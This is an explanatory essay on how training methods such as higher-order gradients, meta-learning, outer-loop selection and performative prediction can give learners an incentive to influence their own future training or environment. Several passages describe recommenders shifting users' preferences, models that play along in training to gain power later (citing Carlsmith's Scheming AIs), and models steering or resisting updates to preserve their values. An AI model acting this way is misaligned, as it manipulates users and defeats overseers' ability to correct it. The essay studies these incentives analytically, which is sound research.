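# Higher-order gradients and the incentive to influence future training

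## Episodes, updates and incentives

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Most such algorithms credit an action only with the reward that follows it within a bounded stretch of behaviour. They ignore the action's slower effect on the data used in the next round of training, and so on what the program becomes. Some training methods do count this effect. One group differentiates through its own updates, which brings second and higher derivatives ("higher-order gradients") into the calculation. Another trains many learners in parallel and keeps those that perform best later on. Under methods like these, a program can get more reward by influencing its own later training or the world in which its later rewards arise. Some designers want this incentive,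 while others want to rule it out but have difficulty telling which methods create it.

### The parts of a reinforcement learner

A policy is the rule that turns what the program (the "agent") observes into probabilities for its possible actions. The rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ. The policy acts in an environment with its own state, and the interaction is often divided into episodes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an episode as ending at a terminal state, after which a new one can begin from a fresh starting state. For incentives, the episode's purpose matters more than the reset. An episode is the stretch of behaviour whose reward the designer means to credit to the actions taken within it.

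The return adds up the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, and shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by getting the reward sooner. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent myopic.

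Training changes θ in small steps. The gradient of a quantity is the list of its slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the quantity rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. If training lowers a loss ℓ (the negative of the return, say), one update reads

θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ).

If the starting point θ changes slightly, the resulting change in θ′ depends on how the gradient varies with θ. The Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, holds this information. For example, the one-parameter loss ℓ = θ² has gradient 2θ and Hessian 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update gives θ′ = θ − 0.2θ = 0.8θ, so shifting θ by 1 shifts θ′ by 0.8. With many parameters, the factor 0.8 becomes the matrix I − ηH, where η is the learning rate, H is the Hessian and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Any calculation that differentiates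 through an update includes this factor.

Many set-ups stack one learning process on top of another. The inner loop makes the ordinary updates to θ. The outer loop is a slower optimization that evaluates the results and adjusts how the inner loop learns by changing quantities called meta-parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the learning rate and the initial parameters among the usual ones, and *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) adds discount factors and the weights of loss terms. In the second paper, the outer loss depends on the meta-parameters through their effect on the learned parameters, so the outer loop optimizes entirely for the consequences of updates.

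### A game against one's own past

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test of these matters that is small enough to work out on paper. It adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here a single agent plays every round against its own previous action, with these rewards:

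| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by 1/2 (compare the entries along either row) and raises the next round's reward by 1 (compare the entries down either column). After the first round, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −1/2. With a discount factor of γ, the value of cooperating once is −1/2 + γ, which is positive whenever γ exceeds 1/2.

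Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so each round is its own episode. The return for an action then includes the immediate loss from cooperating but not the later gain. The policy is a single number, which a sigmoid function (an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between 0 and 1) converts into the probability of defecting. Training can only raise or lower this number. The agent does not observe its previous action, so it cannot play tit for tat.

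An agent passes the test if it settles on defecting and fails if it mostly cooperates, contrary to the usual moral of the prisoner's dilemma, because the designers want only the present round to count. Cooperating always lowers the reward of the current round, so persistent cooperation means that something in the training favours it despite that reduction. The size of the reduction is adjustable, but the test needs one. If cooperating left the current round's reward unchanged or raised it, an agent's cooperation would not show whether later rounds had influenced its training.

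### Three routes into the future

In this game the benefit passes through the environment, which stores the last action. An agent with frozen parameters would still receive the extra 1 after cooperating, so no learning is necessary. This is the environment route, in which present behaviour changes a state of the world that lasts into later episodes.

Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks. In a simulation by Krueger and colleagues, showing readers an article raises their interest in its topic, and readers who like what they are shown come back more often. The recommender can thus improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call this change in the readership auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the distribution of a learner's inputs that the learner's own behaviour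 causes. Snow that causes errors in a crash-prediction system trained on summer data is not an example, because the snow would have fallen anyway. A collision alarm that helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts does cause such a shift, though an unobjectionable one. The worry is about shifts that raise the score by means the designer did not intend. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender trained over long horizons has a direct incentive to move users' preferences to where they are easier to satisfy.

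On the data route, present behaviour changes which data or feedback the next update uses. For example, a navigation app that never sends drivers down a certain side street collects no travel times there, so its next update contains nothing that could correct its low rating of the street. This happens even if the roads and traffic don't change. In reinforcement learning, this route exists whenever the policy gathers its own training data. The term "auto-induced shift" covers the resulting change in the data as well as changes made through the environment route.

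The parameter route can operate even when the data is fixed. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes a robot cook that arrives in an unfamiliar kitchen and has to learn where the pots and spices are. Two such robots could receive identical experience there and still end up different, because one started from parameters that respond better to further training. A robot's present parameters therefore affect both how it cooks now and how the next update changes it.

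The last two routes have a precise form in Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, who work out what happens to a learner's later parameters if one deletes a single training sample. The deletion shifts the parameters by a small amount Δ, and in later rounds of training each step transforms the shift as follows:

new Δ = A × (Δ before the step) + B × (Δ at the start of the round).

Here A is I − (η/b)H, the factor from the one-parameter example with the batch size b added, and it accounts for the parameter route. B accounts for the data route: a shifted policy makes some future samples more likely and others less, and B weights each sample's gradient by that change in likelihood. The paper calls these the optimization effect and the sampling effect. It predicts the effect of removing batches of data on two simulated walking robots, and compares the predictions with actual retraining.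 Adding B to A barely changed the rank correlation, which rose from 0.191 to 0.192 on one robot and stayed at 0.218 on the other. But the comparison covered only two consecutive rounds, the correlations are low, and the paper's proof that the gap stays modest over longer spans assumes a learning rate that falls from round to round. It would be rash to assume the result holds for an agent whose behaviour changes what its human evaluators tell it.

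These are also measurements of influence, which alone does not create an incentive. Every training sample influences later parameters somehow. In a simulated moon-landing task, Liu and colleagues even found samples that looked harmful over a short span of training but proved helpful over a longer one. An incentive also requires that the influence raise the learner's performance. Even then, training may or may not reinforce the behaviour for that reason.

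### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

Krueger and colleagues describe incentives using the terms present, revealed, hidden and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance predicts, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if the behaviour actually occurs.

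In the recommender example, if some readers are harder to predict than others, driving them away would raise accuracy, so the incentive is present. A myopic algorithm can hide this incentive because it ignores the recommender's effect on the future readership. An outer loop that compares recommenders after their readerships have changed may reveal it. Even then, a recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles put off which readers, or because improving the predictions raises accuracy more.

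This makes negative results hard to interpret. If a recommender does not influence its readers, the incentive may be hidden, or it may be revealed but the recommender has had too little training to act on it. The game is simple enough that a learner can be expected to act on a revealed incentive, which removes most of that ambiguity.

Having no incentive to change something also differs from having an incentive to preserve it. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers' opinions might still change them by accident, but it would gain nothing by hiding a persuasive essay, whereas a recommender with an incentive to preserve those opinions would. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer the absence of an incentive, since people should be free to change their preferences in response to good arguments. A designer who penalizes every change in users' preferences creates an incentive to preserve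 them. Carroll and colleagues suggest a less strict standard, which could treat as safe any shift that would have happened without the system's interference.

### Where an episode really ends

Even if we call one round of the game an episode, training may give a model an incentive to affect later rounds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user, after which the designer gives reward. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. Consequences after that span have no direct causal effect on the gradients. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized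 episode cannot exceed six months, and it may be far shorter.

Carlsmith's illustration closely resembles the game above. Each day an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent, and the designer calls each day an episode. If training still pushes the agent towards giving, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

The concept bounds the pressure that training exerts but doesn't determine which goals the model acquires. A model rewarded for gold coins collected within ten minutes could still acquire the goal of collecting coins for all time, which might score just as well. This matters to Carlsmith because his report concerns models that play along in training to gain power afterwards. He concedes that the concept's boundary is also blurry. If a supervisor is very good at forecasting how many coins an action will bring in next week, and rewards the action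 today on that forecast, the gradient reflects next week's coins before they exist. Carlsmith excludes such cases by counting only consequences that have already happened when the gradient arrives, but he notes that forecasts of this kind could train a long-horizon optimizer inside a short episode.

An episode can also be longer than the unit that seems natural. Training a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) also rewards computations at one token that help with later ones, so a single prediction is too short to count as the model's episode. In meta-reinforcement learning, as Beck and colleagues describe it, the agent goes through a "trial" of several episodes on the same task. The environment resets after each episode, but the objective sums the returns across the trial, and in some versions ignores the first few episodes. A robot cook could spend its first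 episode opening cupboards and earn nothing, and training could still reinforce that behaviour because it made the later meals better. Formally, the whole trial is one episode of a larger problem. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses a similar layout for language models. The environment resets with every episode, but the transcript of all earlier attempts stays in the model's context, where it can help the next attempt without any change in parameters.

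So neither a reset nor a discount factor of 0 determines where the boundary lies. With the same reward table and discount factor, Krueger and colleagues found that a plain policy gradient learned to defect, but that cooperation appeared once an outer loop selected among learners. Carlsmith advises first reading the details of the training process, and also running experiments. Reading the details mostly means tracing which rewards enter the update for which action. If an update credits each action only with its own round's reward, no action gets credit for the extra 1 that cooperating adds to the next round's reward. If it credits every action with the summed reward of ten rounds, nine of the ten actions can get that credit.

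## Why a first-order policy gradient treats future training as fixed

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, and its formula shows which rewards count towards which actions. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that its updates follow the gradient of expected reward in tasks with immediate reward and in certain tasks with delayed reward.

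### From expected return to an update

Let τ be the complete record of one episode: its states, actions and rewards. A policy with parameters θ produces each possible record with some probability p(τ; θ), so its expected return is

J(θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) G(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible records. The return of a particular record is a fixed number, so θ matters only through the probabilities:

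∇J = Σ ∇p(τ; θ) G(τ).

A learner can't list every possible episode, but it can sample some. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so ∇p equals p∇log p, and the sum becomes an average over sampled episodes:

∇J = E[G(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ)].

Statisticians call the vector ∇log p(τ; θ) the score. It points in the direction that makes the record τ more likely, and REINFORCE moves θ along it by an amount proportional to the return.

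The probability of a record is a product. It contains the probability of the starting state and then, for each step, the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment moves to the next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. If θ affects only the policy, the other parts have zero slope, and what remains is

∇log p(τ; θ) = Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ),

where π is the policy's probability for the action aₜ in the state sₜ. The learner can compute this without knowing anything about how the environment works.

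The score also averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to 1, so making some records more likely makes others less likely. Adding a constant to every return therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

The policy gradient derivation assumes that only the policy depends on θ and that everything else is constant. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, states this assumption explicitly. It is usually harmless within one episode, but less so once a second episode begins, because the second episode's starting state may depend on what the policy did in the first.

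### The derivative over the whole of training

Take two episodes with one update between them. The first starts with parameters θ₁ and a world in state w₁, and produces the record τ₁. Then

θ₂ = θ₁ + η g(θ₁, τ₁)

w₂ = f(w₁, τ₁),

where g is the training algorithm's estimate of the gradient and f describes what the first episode leaves behind in the world. The second episode runs with θ₂ and w₂ and produces τ₂.

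Suppose we want the derivative of the total expected return, G₁ + G₂, with respect to θ₁. The probability of both records together is p(τ₁; θ₁, w₁) × p(τ₂; θ₂, w₂), and θ₁ appears in it twice: openly in the first factor, and inside θ₂ in the second. The same logarithm trick gives

∇(total) = E[G₁S₁] + E[G₂S₁] + E[G₂MᵀS₂].

Here S₁ is the score of the first episode with respect to θ₁, and S₂ that of the second with respect to θ₂. M is the matrix that says how θ₂ moves when θ₁ moves and τ₁ stays the same. (A fourth product, G₁ with S₂, averages to zero because the first return is already settled when the second episode begins.)

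| Term | What it credits | Route |
|---|---|---|
| E[G₁S₁] | First-episode behaviour, with the first return | None: this is REINFORCE |
| E[G₂S₁] | First-episode behaviour, with the second return | Data and environment |
| E[G₂MᵀS₂] | First-episode parameters, for where the update takes them | Parameter |

With more episodes, every later return adds terms of the last two kinds. REINFORCE keeps only the first term when it updates θ₁.

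The third term is where the second derivatives come in. For REINFORCE the gradient estimate g is G₁S₁, and S₁ is itself a slope, so

M = I + ηG₁∇²log p(τ₁; θ₁, w₁).

This is the counterpart of the matrix I − ηH from the previous section. The I term reflects only that parameters persist, so a change to θ₁ carries over to θ₂. REINFORCE recovers that term in the second episode, when it computes E[G₂S₂] afresh, but it never recovers the term containing η, which measures how the change to θ₁ altered the update.

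The second term is easy to overlook because it has no second derivatives. G₂ depends on the first episode through both the update (θ₂) and the world (w₂). Setting the learning rate to zero leaves only the route through the world, and resetting the world leaves only the route through the update. If both are done, the second return no longer depends on the first episode, so the term is zero. When both routes are open, the formula multiplies S₁ by G₂, a single number that doesn't separate their effects. A recommender that gets credit for tomorrow's clicks therefore gets credit both for changing readers' tastes and for eliciting clicks that make good training data, in whatever mixture produced the result.

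### What a stop-gradient does

Machine-learning software computes derivatives by working backwards through every arithmetic step. A stop-gradient tells the software to treat a quantity as constant during this process, without changing its value. For example, at x = 3, x² has value 9 and slope 6. If we write it as x times x and put a stop-gradient on one factor, the value is still 9 but the slope is 3.

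REINFORCE differentiates G log π(a | s; θ) with a stop-gradient on G. Programmers often don't need to write the stop-gradient explicitly, because the recorded actions and rewards enter the update as plain numbers, with no record of their dependence on the parameters that produced them. Each update also takes the current θ as a starting point, with no record of its dependence on earlier updates.

Removing a stop-gradient from the update restores the third term in the table but not the second, because the actions in τ₁ are samples and the software can't differentiate through a sampled action back to θ₁. To get the second term, the designer has to multiply the first episode's score by the second episode's return. A stop-gradient removes the credit for the first episode's influence on the second but leaves the influence itself unchanged.

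### The game, worked through

In the game against one's own past, let cₜ be the probability of cooperating in round t. The reward table amounts to −1/2, plus 1 if the agent cooperated last round, minus 1/2 if it cooperates now. The expected reward is therefore

E[Rₜ] = cₜ₋₁ − cₜ/2 − 1/2.

The derivative of the current round's expected reward with respect to cₜ is −1/2, and a policy gradient with one-round episodes follows this derivative. The next round's expected reward contains cₜ with a coefficient of +1, so adding that reward makes the derivative −1/2 + 1 = +1/2. When the next round's policy is held fixed, the entire +1 comes through the environment route.

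A gain of 1 that the agent really does receive might be expected to leave some mark on the training. It does, but in the wrong place. Suppose the agent cooperates half the time. In the version that Krueger and colleagues use, raising the parameter makes defection likelier, and at this point the score is +1/2 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. Multiplying each reward by its score gives the update, before the learning rate:

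| | Defects now | Cooperates now | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/4 | +1/2 | +1/8 |
| **Cooperated last round** | +1/4 | 0 | +1/8 |

Having cooperated last round adds 1/2 to the update if the agent now defects and subtracts 1/2 if it now cooperates. These effects cancel on average because the agent receives the extra 1 whichever action it now takes. The average update is +1/8 towards defection in both rows.

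The gap between the two derivatives grows with the number of rounds. If an agent uses the same c for ten rounds, its own-round derivatives add up to −5. The derivative of its total reward is +4, because cooperating in each of the first nine rounds also raises the reward in the next round.

### When the data react to a prediction

The same split is cleaner in supervised learning. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In its framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and the model's performative risk is its expected loss on D(θ).

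Performative prediction has two kinds of solution. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The test for stability therefore compares models with the data held fixed, while the test for optimality includes each model's effect on the data.

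The gradient of the performative risk has two parts, which Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, write out as

E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)],

where z is a data point drawn from D(θ) and p is its probability under that distribution. The first part holds the data fixed and improves the predictions. The second has the form of REINFORCE, with the population's response in place of the policy: it favours parameters that make low-loss data more common. Ordinary retraining uses only the first part and comes to rest where that part is zero.

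Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias the coin would have without the forecast's influence and ε is the strength of that influence. Under squared-error loss, the stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε).

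If μ and ε are both 0.2, the part of the gradient with the data held fixed is 1.6θ − 0.4, and the part through the data is −0.4θ. The first part is zero at θ = 0.25, and the sum of the two is zero at θ = 1/3.

| | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True chance of heads | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| **Optimal** | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecaster is the less calibrated of the two, overstating the chance of heads by nearly seven percentage points. It scores better because its overstatement makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining it on the coin tosses produced under its forecast would lower θ to 0.267. The loss on those tosses would fall to 0.1789, but once the coin reacted to the new forecast, the loss would be 0.186, higher than before retraining.

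How much a learner loses by ignoring its effect on the data depends on how strong that effect is. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is suitably well behaved and the data react only mildly to the model, retraining converges to a stable model close to the optimal one. Miller and colleagues found that the stable model can nevertheless be the worst one available. In a simple instance of their construction, every data point z equals 0.75θ and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. The best response to a given z is θ = z, so each round of retraining shrinks θ by a quarter, and θ converges to 0. The performative risk (the loss on the data the model itself produces) is −θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 0.

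The game has the same structure. If we hold the past fixed, defecting is the best reply, so always defecting is stable. But it earns an average reward of −1/2, the lowest of any constant probability of cooperating, while always cooperating is optimal.

Researchers have carried the distinction over to reinforcement learning. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most work in the field ignores how a deployed policy changes its environment. Earlier methods for the performative case repeatedly solved an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in the environment that the last policy had produced, then deployed the solution. Chen and Huang instead estimate the full "performative policy gradient" by comparing slightly different policies, each in the environment that it produces. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global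 Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies stability, which compares the deployed policy with alternatives in the environment that the deployed policy produced, rather than in the environments that the alternatives would produce. Mandal proves that, with a suitable algorithm, a learner that ignores its own effects on the environment can still reach a local form of stability, on average over the policies it deploys, even if the environment reacts abruptly.

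Including the second part of the gradient takes deliberate work in supervised learning, because the learner doesn't know how the population will respond. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, assume a known family of distributions and estimate the response from how the data changed over previous deployments. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also estimates the two parts separately, using small perturbations of the model. A policy-gradient learner already has the score of its own actions, so it needs only a later reward to multiply that score by, and a designer could supply one by accident by misplacing a single sum.

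### Three conditions for blindness

A policy gradient assigns no credit for effects on later episodes if three conditions hold: returns don't cross episode boundaries, no critic carries value across them, and no outer loop evaluates later results. The game shows what happens when each condition fails.

Suppose the algorithm adds up rewards over two rounds and credits the sum to the action in the first. The derivative for that action changes from −1/2 to +1/2, and the agent learns to cooperate in the first round of each pair. Later rewards can also enter the update with the opposite sign. Many implementations subtract the average return of a batch from every return to reduce noise. If a batch consists of ten consecutive rounds, that average includes both an action's own reward and the next round's, so for every action except the last, the update subtracts a tenth of the action's combined effect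 on the two. The derivative for those actions falls to −0.55. The update now includes the next round's reward, but in this case the error pushes the agent further towards defecting.

A critic is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given state. Many algorithms add up a few actual rewards and use the critic's estimate in place of the rest, which is called bootstrapping. The estimate should be set to zero at the end of an episode. If the programmer leaves it in, the critic in the game can learn that a round after cooperation is worth 1 more than a round after defection. The derivative then becomes −1/2 + γ, or +0.49 with a discount factor γ of 0.99, even though no return includes a reward from the next round. This can only happen if the critic receives the previous action as an input. Otherwise its estimate is the same after either action, and the derivative stays at −1/2.

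Setting the discount factor to 0 removes later rewards and the critic's estimate from the return, but it doesn't affect the third condition. An outer loop that compares whole agents after many rounds can still keep those that cooperate, because they earn more, even though every inner update pushed towards defection. Stop-gradients don't block such a loop either, because it needs no derivatives.

These conditions apply to policy gradients. Q-learning estimates a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. Krueger and colleagues found that it sometimes cooperates even with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, because successive actions are correlated. Longer episodes make the first two conditions harder to check. A task with many steps needs a positive discount factor inside the episode, and the programmer then has to cut the return and the critic at the right step.

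### Influence without reward

A policy can change its own training whether or not the gradient rewards it for doing so, most simply by accident. Izzo and colleagues describe a learner that picks θ between −1 and 1 to minimize θz, where the average of z depends on θ. If that average is 2θ + 1, deploying θ = 1 makes it 3, and the loss on that data is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying θ = −1 makes the average −1, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1 again. Full retraining therefore swings the data back and forth indefinitely, without benefit to the learner, whose average loss is 2, whereas a constant θ of −1/4 would achieve −1/8.

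A model could also influence its training on purpose because of a goal it already has. This differs from an incentive from the optimizer, which is a property of the training set-up and which, in a case as simple as the game, we can calculate before training any agent. The goal belongs to a particular set of parameters, and the model can keep it after training has stopped. An assistant that wanted to preserve its present values might answer its evaluators with that in mind, even if no update had ever credited it with a later reward.

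A first-order policy gradient strengthens or weakens behaviour that influences later training according to how that behaviour affects reward within its own episode. If the behaviour lowers that reward, the gradient weakens it, just as it weakens cooperation in the game. If the behaviour doesn't change the reward, the gradient neither strengthens nor weakens it. Similarly, if cooperating in the game didn't lower current reward, the gradient wouldn't push an agent that already cooperates to stop. If the behaviour raises the reward, the gradient strengthens it and may also strengthen the goal behind it.

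Some parameters presumably control how far ahead a model plans, and when planning past the end of an episode lowers reward, the gradient pushes them towards a shorter horizon. Some would argue that training should therefore wear away long-term goals of any kind, but this only works if those goals lower reward during training. An agent trained on long episodes learns to plan ahead within them, and if planning past the end never lowers its reward, no update teaches it to stop there. Continuing to plan may even be simpler to learn when episodes aren't cleanly separated, as when a robot starts each episode with the room as it left it.

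A model's goals may extend beyond what the updates reward. Carlsmith's model that collects coins for all time, although training rewards only ten minutes of collecting, would be an example. *Scheming AIs* adds that designers may even seek this result if they want long-term planning but are working with short-term feedback. Researchers have also begun to study models that resist reinforcement learning, where a goal already in the model works against the intended effect of the updates. The three conditions can't exclude any of these cases, because they concern only what the updates reward.

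## Implicit higher-order terms in ordinary stochastic gradient descent

A single policy-gradient update contains no second derivatives, but they appear when we express the combined effect of two successive updates in terms of the initial parameters, because the learner computes the second gradient at the parameters produced by the first update. These second-derivative terms arise in every run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a minibatch, a small random portion of the data. They resemble terms that some designers deliberately add to make a learner respond well to further training. Ordinary training might therefore already reward parameters for their effect on later training.

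### Two steps on different minibatches

Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses on two minibatches, with gradients g₁ and g₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂, all measured at the starting parameters θ. The first step moves the learner by −ηg₁. At the new point, the gradient of the second loss is no longer g₂ but approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁. The two steps together therefore move θ by

−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁,

plus terms of order η³. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derive this expansion and then average it over the order of the minibatches. If L₂ comes first, the last term is η²H₁g₂ instead. When both orders are equally likely, the average is

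(η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = (η²/2)∇(g₁ · g₂),

where the product rule gives the right-hand side. The extra term moves θ in the direction that increases the inner product of the two gradients.

A step on the first minibatch changes the loss on the second by about −η(g₁ · g₂). If the inner product is large and positive, learning from one minibatch also lowers the loss on the other.

In a simple numerical example, a single parameter θ starts at 0, the losses are (θ − 1)² and (θ − 3)², and the learning rate is 1/64. The starting gradients are −2 and −6, so applying both at the starting point would move θ by 8/64, or 0.1250. Two successive steps move it by 0.1240 in one order and 0.1221 in the other, which averages to 0.1230. The second-order term is about −0.002, or 1.6% of the movement. With a learning rate of 0.001, it would be 0.1%.

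In this example the term only slows the learner down. The first step has already reduced the other loss, so the second gradient is smaller than it was at the start. If the learner moves less far, both gradients stay larger, and so does their inner product. A larger inner product can therefore simply mean that there is more left to learn. In a neural network the gradients can also change direction, and then the term can favour parameters at which the gradients of different minibatches point the same way.

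### Reptile and MAML

Nichol and colleagues use the expansion to explain Reptile, their method for finding initial parameters that allow fast learning of new tasks. Reptile samples a task, takes several gradient steps on it, moves the initial parameters part of the way towards the result, then repeats with another task. With one step per task, this is ordinary training on a mixture of tasks. With more steps, the inner products are between gradients from minibatches of the same task, so the second-order terms favour parameters at which training on some of a task's data improves performance on the rest.

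MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) includes such terms by design, because it differentiates the loss after adaptation through the updates that led to it. First-order MAML drops the second derivatives and simply uses the gradient at the adapted parameters. For k minibatches per task, Nichol and colleagues find the following average coefficients, where the inner-product term is half the gradient of g₁ · g₂:

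| Method | Ordinary gradient | Inner-product term | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MAML** | 1 | 2(k − 1)η | 2(k − 1)η |
| **First-order MAML** | 1 | (k − 1)η | (k − 1)η |
| **Reptile** | k | k(k − 1)η/2 | (k − 1)η/2 |

First-order MAML keeps half of MAML's inner-product term without computing second derivatives. Relative to the ordinary gradient, the term is a quarter as strong in Reptile as in MAML. In all three methods, the term's strength relative to the ordinary gradient grows with the number of steps k, but the approximation holds only while kη is small, where η is the learning rate.

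The experiments partly support this. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, an outer update that used only the first gradient worked badly. Two-step Reptile did worse than two-step first-order MAML, as expected from the ratios, and all the multi-step methods improved with more minibatches. In reinforcement learning, however, Nichol and colleagues had only negative results with Reptile, because ordinary training on all the tasks together was already a strong baseline.

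They also suggest that the analysis may apply to SGD in general. An ordinary run draws its minibatches from the whole data set rather than from one task at a time, but the algebra is the same, so SGD may favour parameters at which learning from some examples improves performance on others.

### Backward error analysis

The expansion above compares two steps with one larger step from the same starting point. Gradient flow is another possible baseline. It is the smooth path a learner would follow if it took infinitely small steps downhill. Real steps have a finite length, so they leave this path. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis, finds a slightly different loss whose gradient flow passes much closer to the points the real steps reach.

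Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, apply it to full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step. Write the flow as

dθ/dt = −g + ηf,

where g is the gradient of the loss L and f is an unknown correction. Over a time η, this flow moves θ by

−ηg + η²(f + Hg/2),

plus smaller terms. The part with Hg/2 appears because the gradient changes along the path. A real step moves θ by exactly −ηg, so the bracket has to be zero and f = −Hg/2. Since Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², the squared length of g, this equals −¼∇‖g‖². The corrected flow therefore runs downhill on the modified loss

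L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The loss θ² from the first section provides a check. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step takes θ to 0.8θ. Gradient flow on the original loss takes it to 0.819θ in the same time, and gradient flow on the modified loss takes it to 0.803θ.

The added term penalizes steep slopes, and Barrett and Dherin call its effect implicit gradient regularization. The term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't help a learner escape a local minimum, but it can affect which of several equally good solutions the learner reaches. In one of their examples, a model with parameters a and b predicts abx for an input x and has a single data point to fit, so every pair with the right product ab fits perfectly. Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates led to pairs with a smaller a² + b², where the surrounding slopes are gentler.

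### The minibatch version

These two results seem to conflict. Nichol's term increases the inner product of two gradients. If the two minibatches are identical, that product is the squared length of the gradient, which implicit gradient regularization reduces. The difference lies in the baseline, as the example with the two losses shows:

| Procedure | Distance moved from 0 |
|---|---|
| **One step using both starting gradients** | 0.1250 |
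| **Two successive steps, averaged over order** | 0.1230 |
| **Gradient flow on the modified loss** | 0.1230 |
| **Gradient flow on the average loss** | 0.1212 |

The two steps fall short of the single large step but overshoot gradient flow. In general, gradient flow on the average of the two losses, run for a time 2η, has the second-order part

(η²/2)∇(g₁ · g₂) + (η²/4)∇(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²).

The first piece is Nichol's inner-product term. Two SGD steps also contain this term but lack the second piece. The inner-product term therefore cancels when SGD is compared with gradient flow, leaving a penalty on the size of each minibatch's gradient.

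Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, carry out this calculation for an epoch, meaning one pass through the training data in m minibatches. Averaged over the order of the minibatches, SGD stays close to gradient flow on

L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇Lₖ‖²,

where L is the average loss and Lₖ is the loss on minibatch k. The penalty splits into the squared length of the full gradient and the spread of the minibatch gradients around it. If individual examples have diverse gradients, the spread dominates, and its weight is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Smaller batches therefore penalize disagreement between gradients more strongly.

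Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on an image classifier, for which the best learning rate was 1/64. When they trained at 1/512 instead, adding the penalty explicitly to the loss raised test accuracy, and the best coefficient for the penalty was also 1/64. This is good evidence that the term affects ordinary training, but the derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of minibatches per epoch is small. With batches of 32 and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that product is about 24 at the best learning rate. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme and say higher-order terms may matter in practice.

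Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, derive a modified loss for the exact minibatches a learner used, without averaging over their order. For two steps, this loss penalises the length of the combined gradient and favours a large inner product between the two minibatches' gradients. The first minibatch's gradient is treated as a constant, fixed at its value before either step. A learner can increase the inner product by aligning the gradients or by making the second one longer, which works against the penalty. Rosca and Deisenroth leave the question of which happens in deep networks to later work.

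### Adam and a second player

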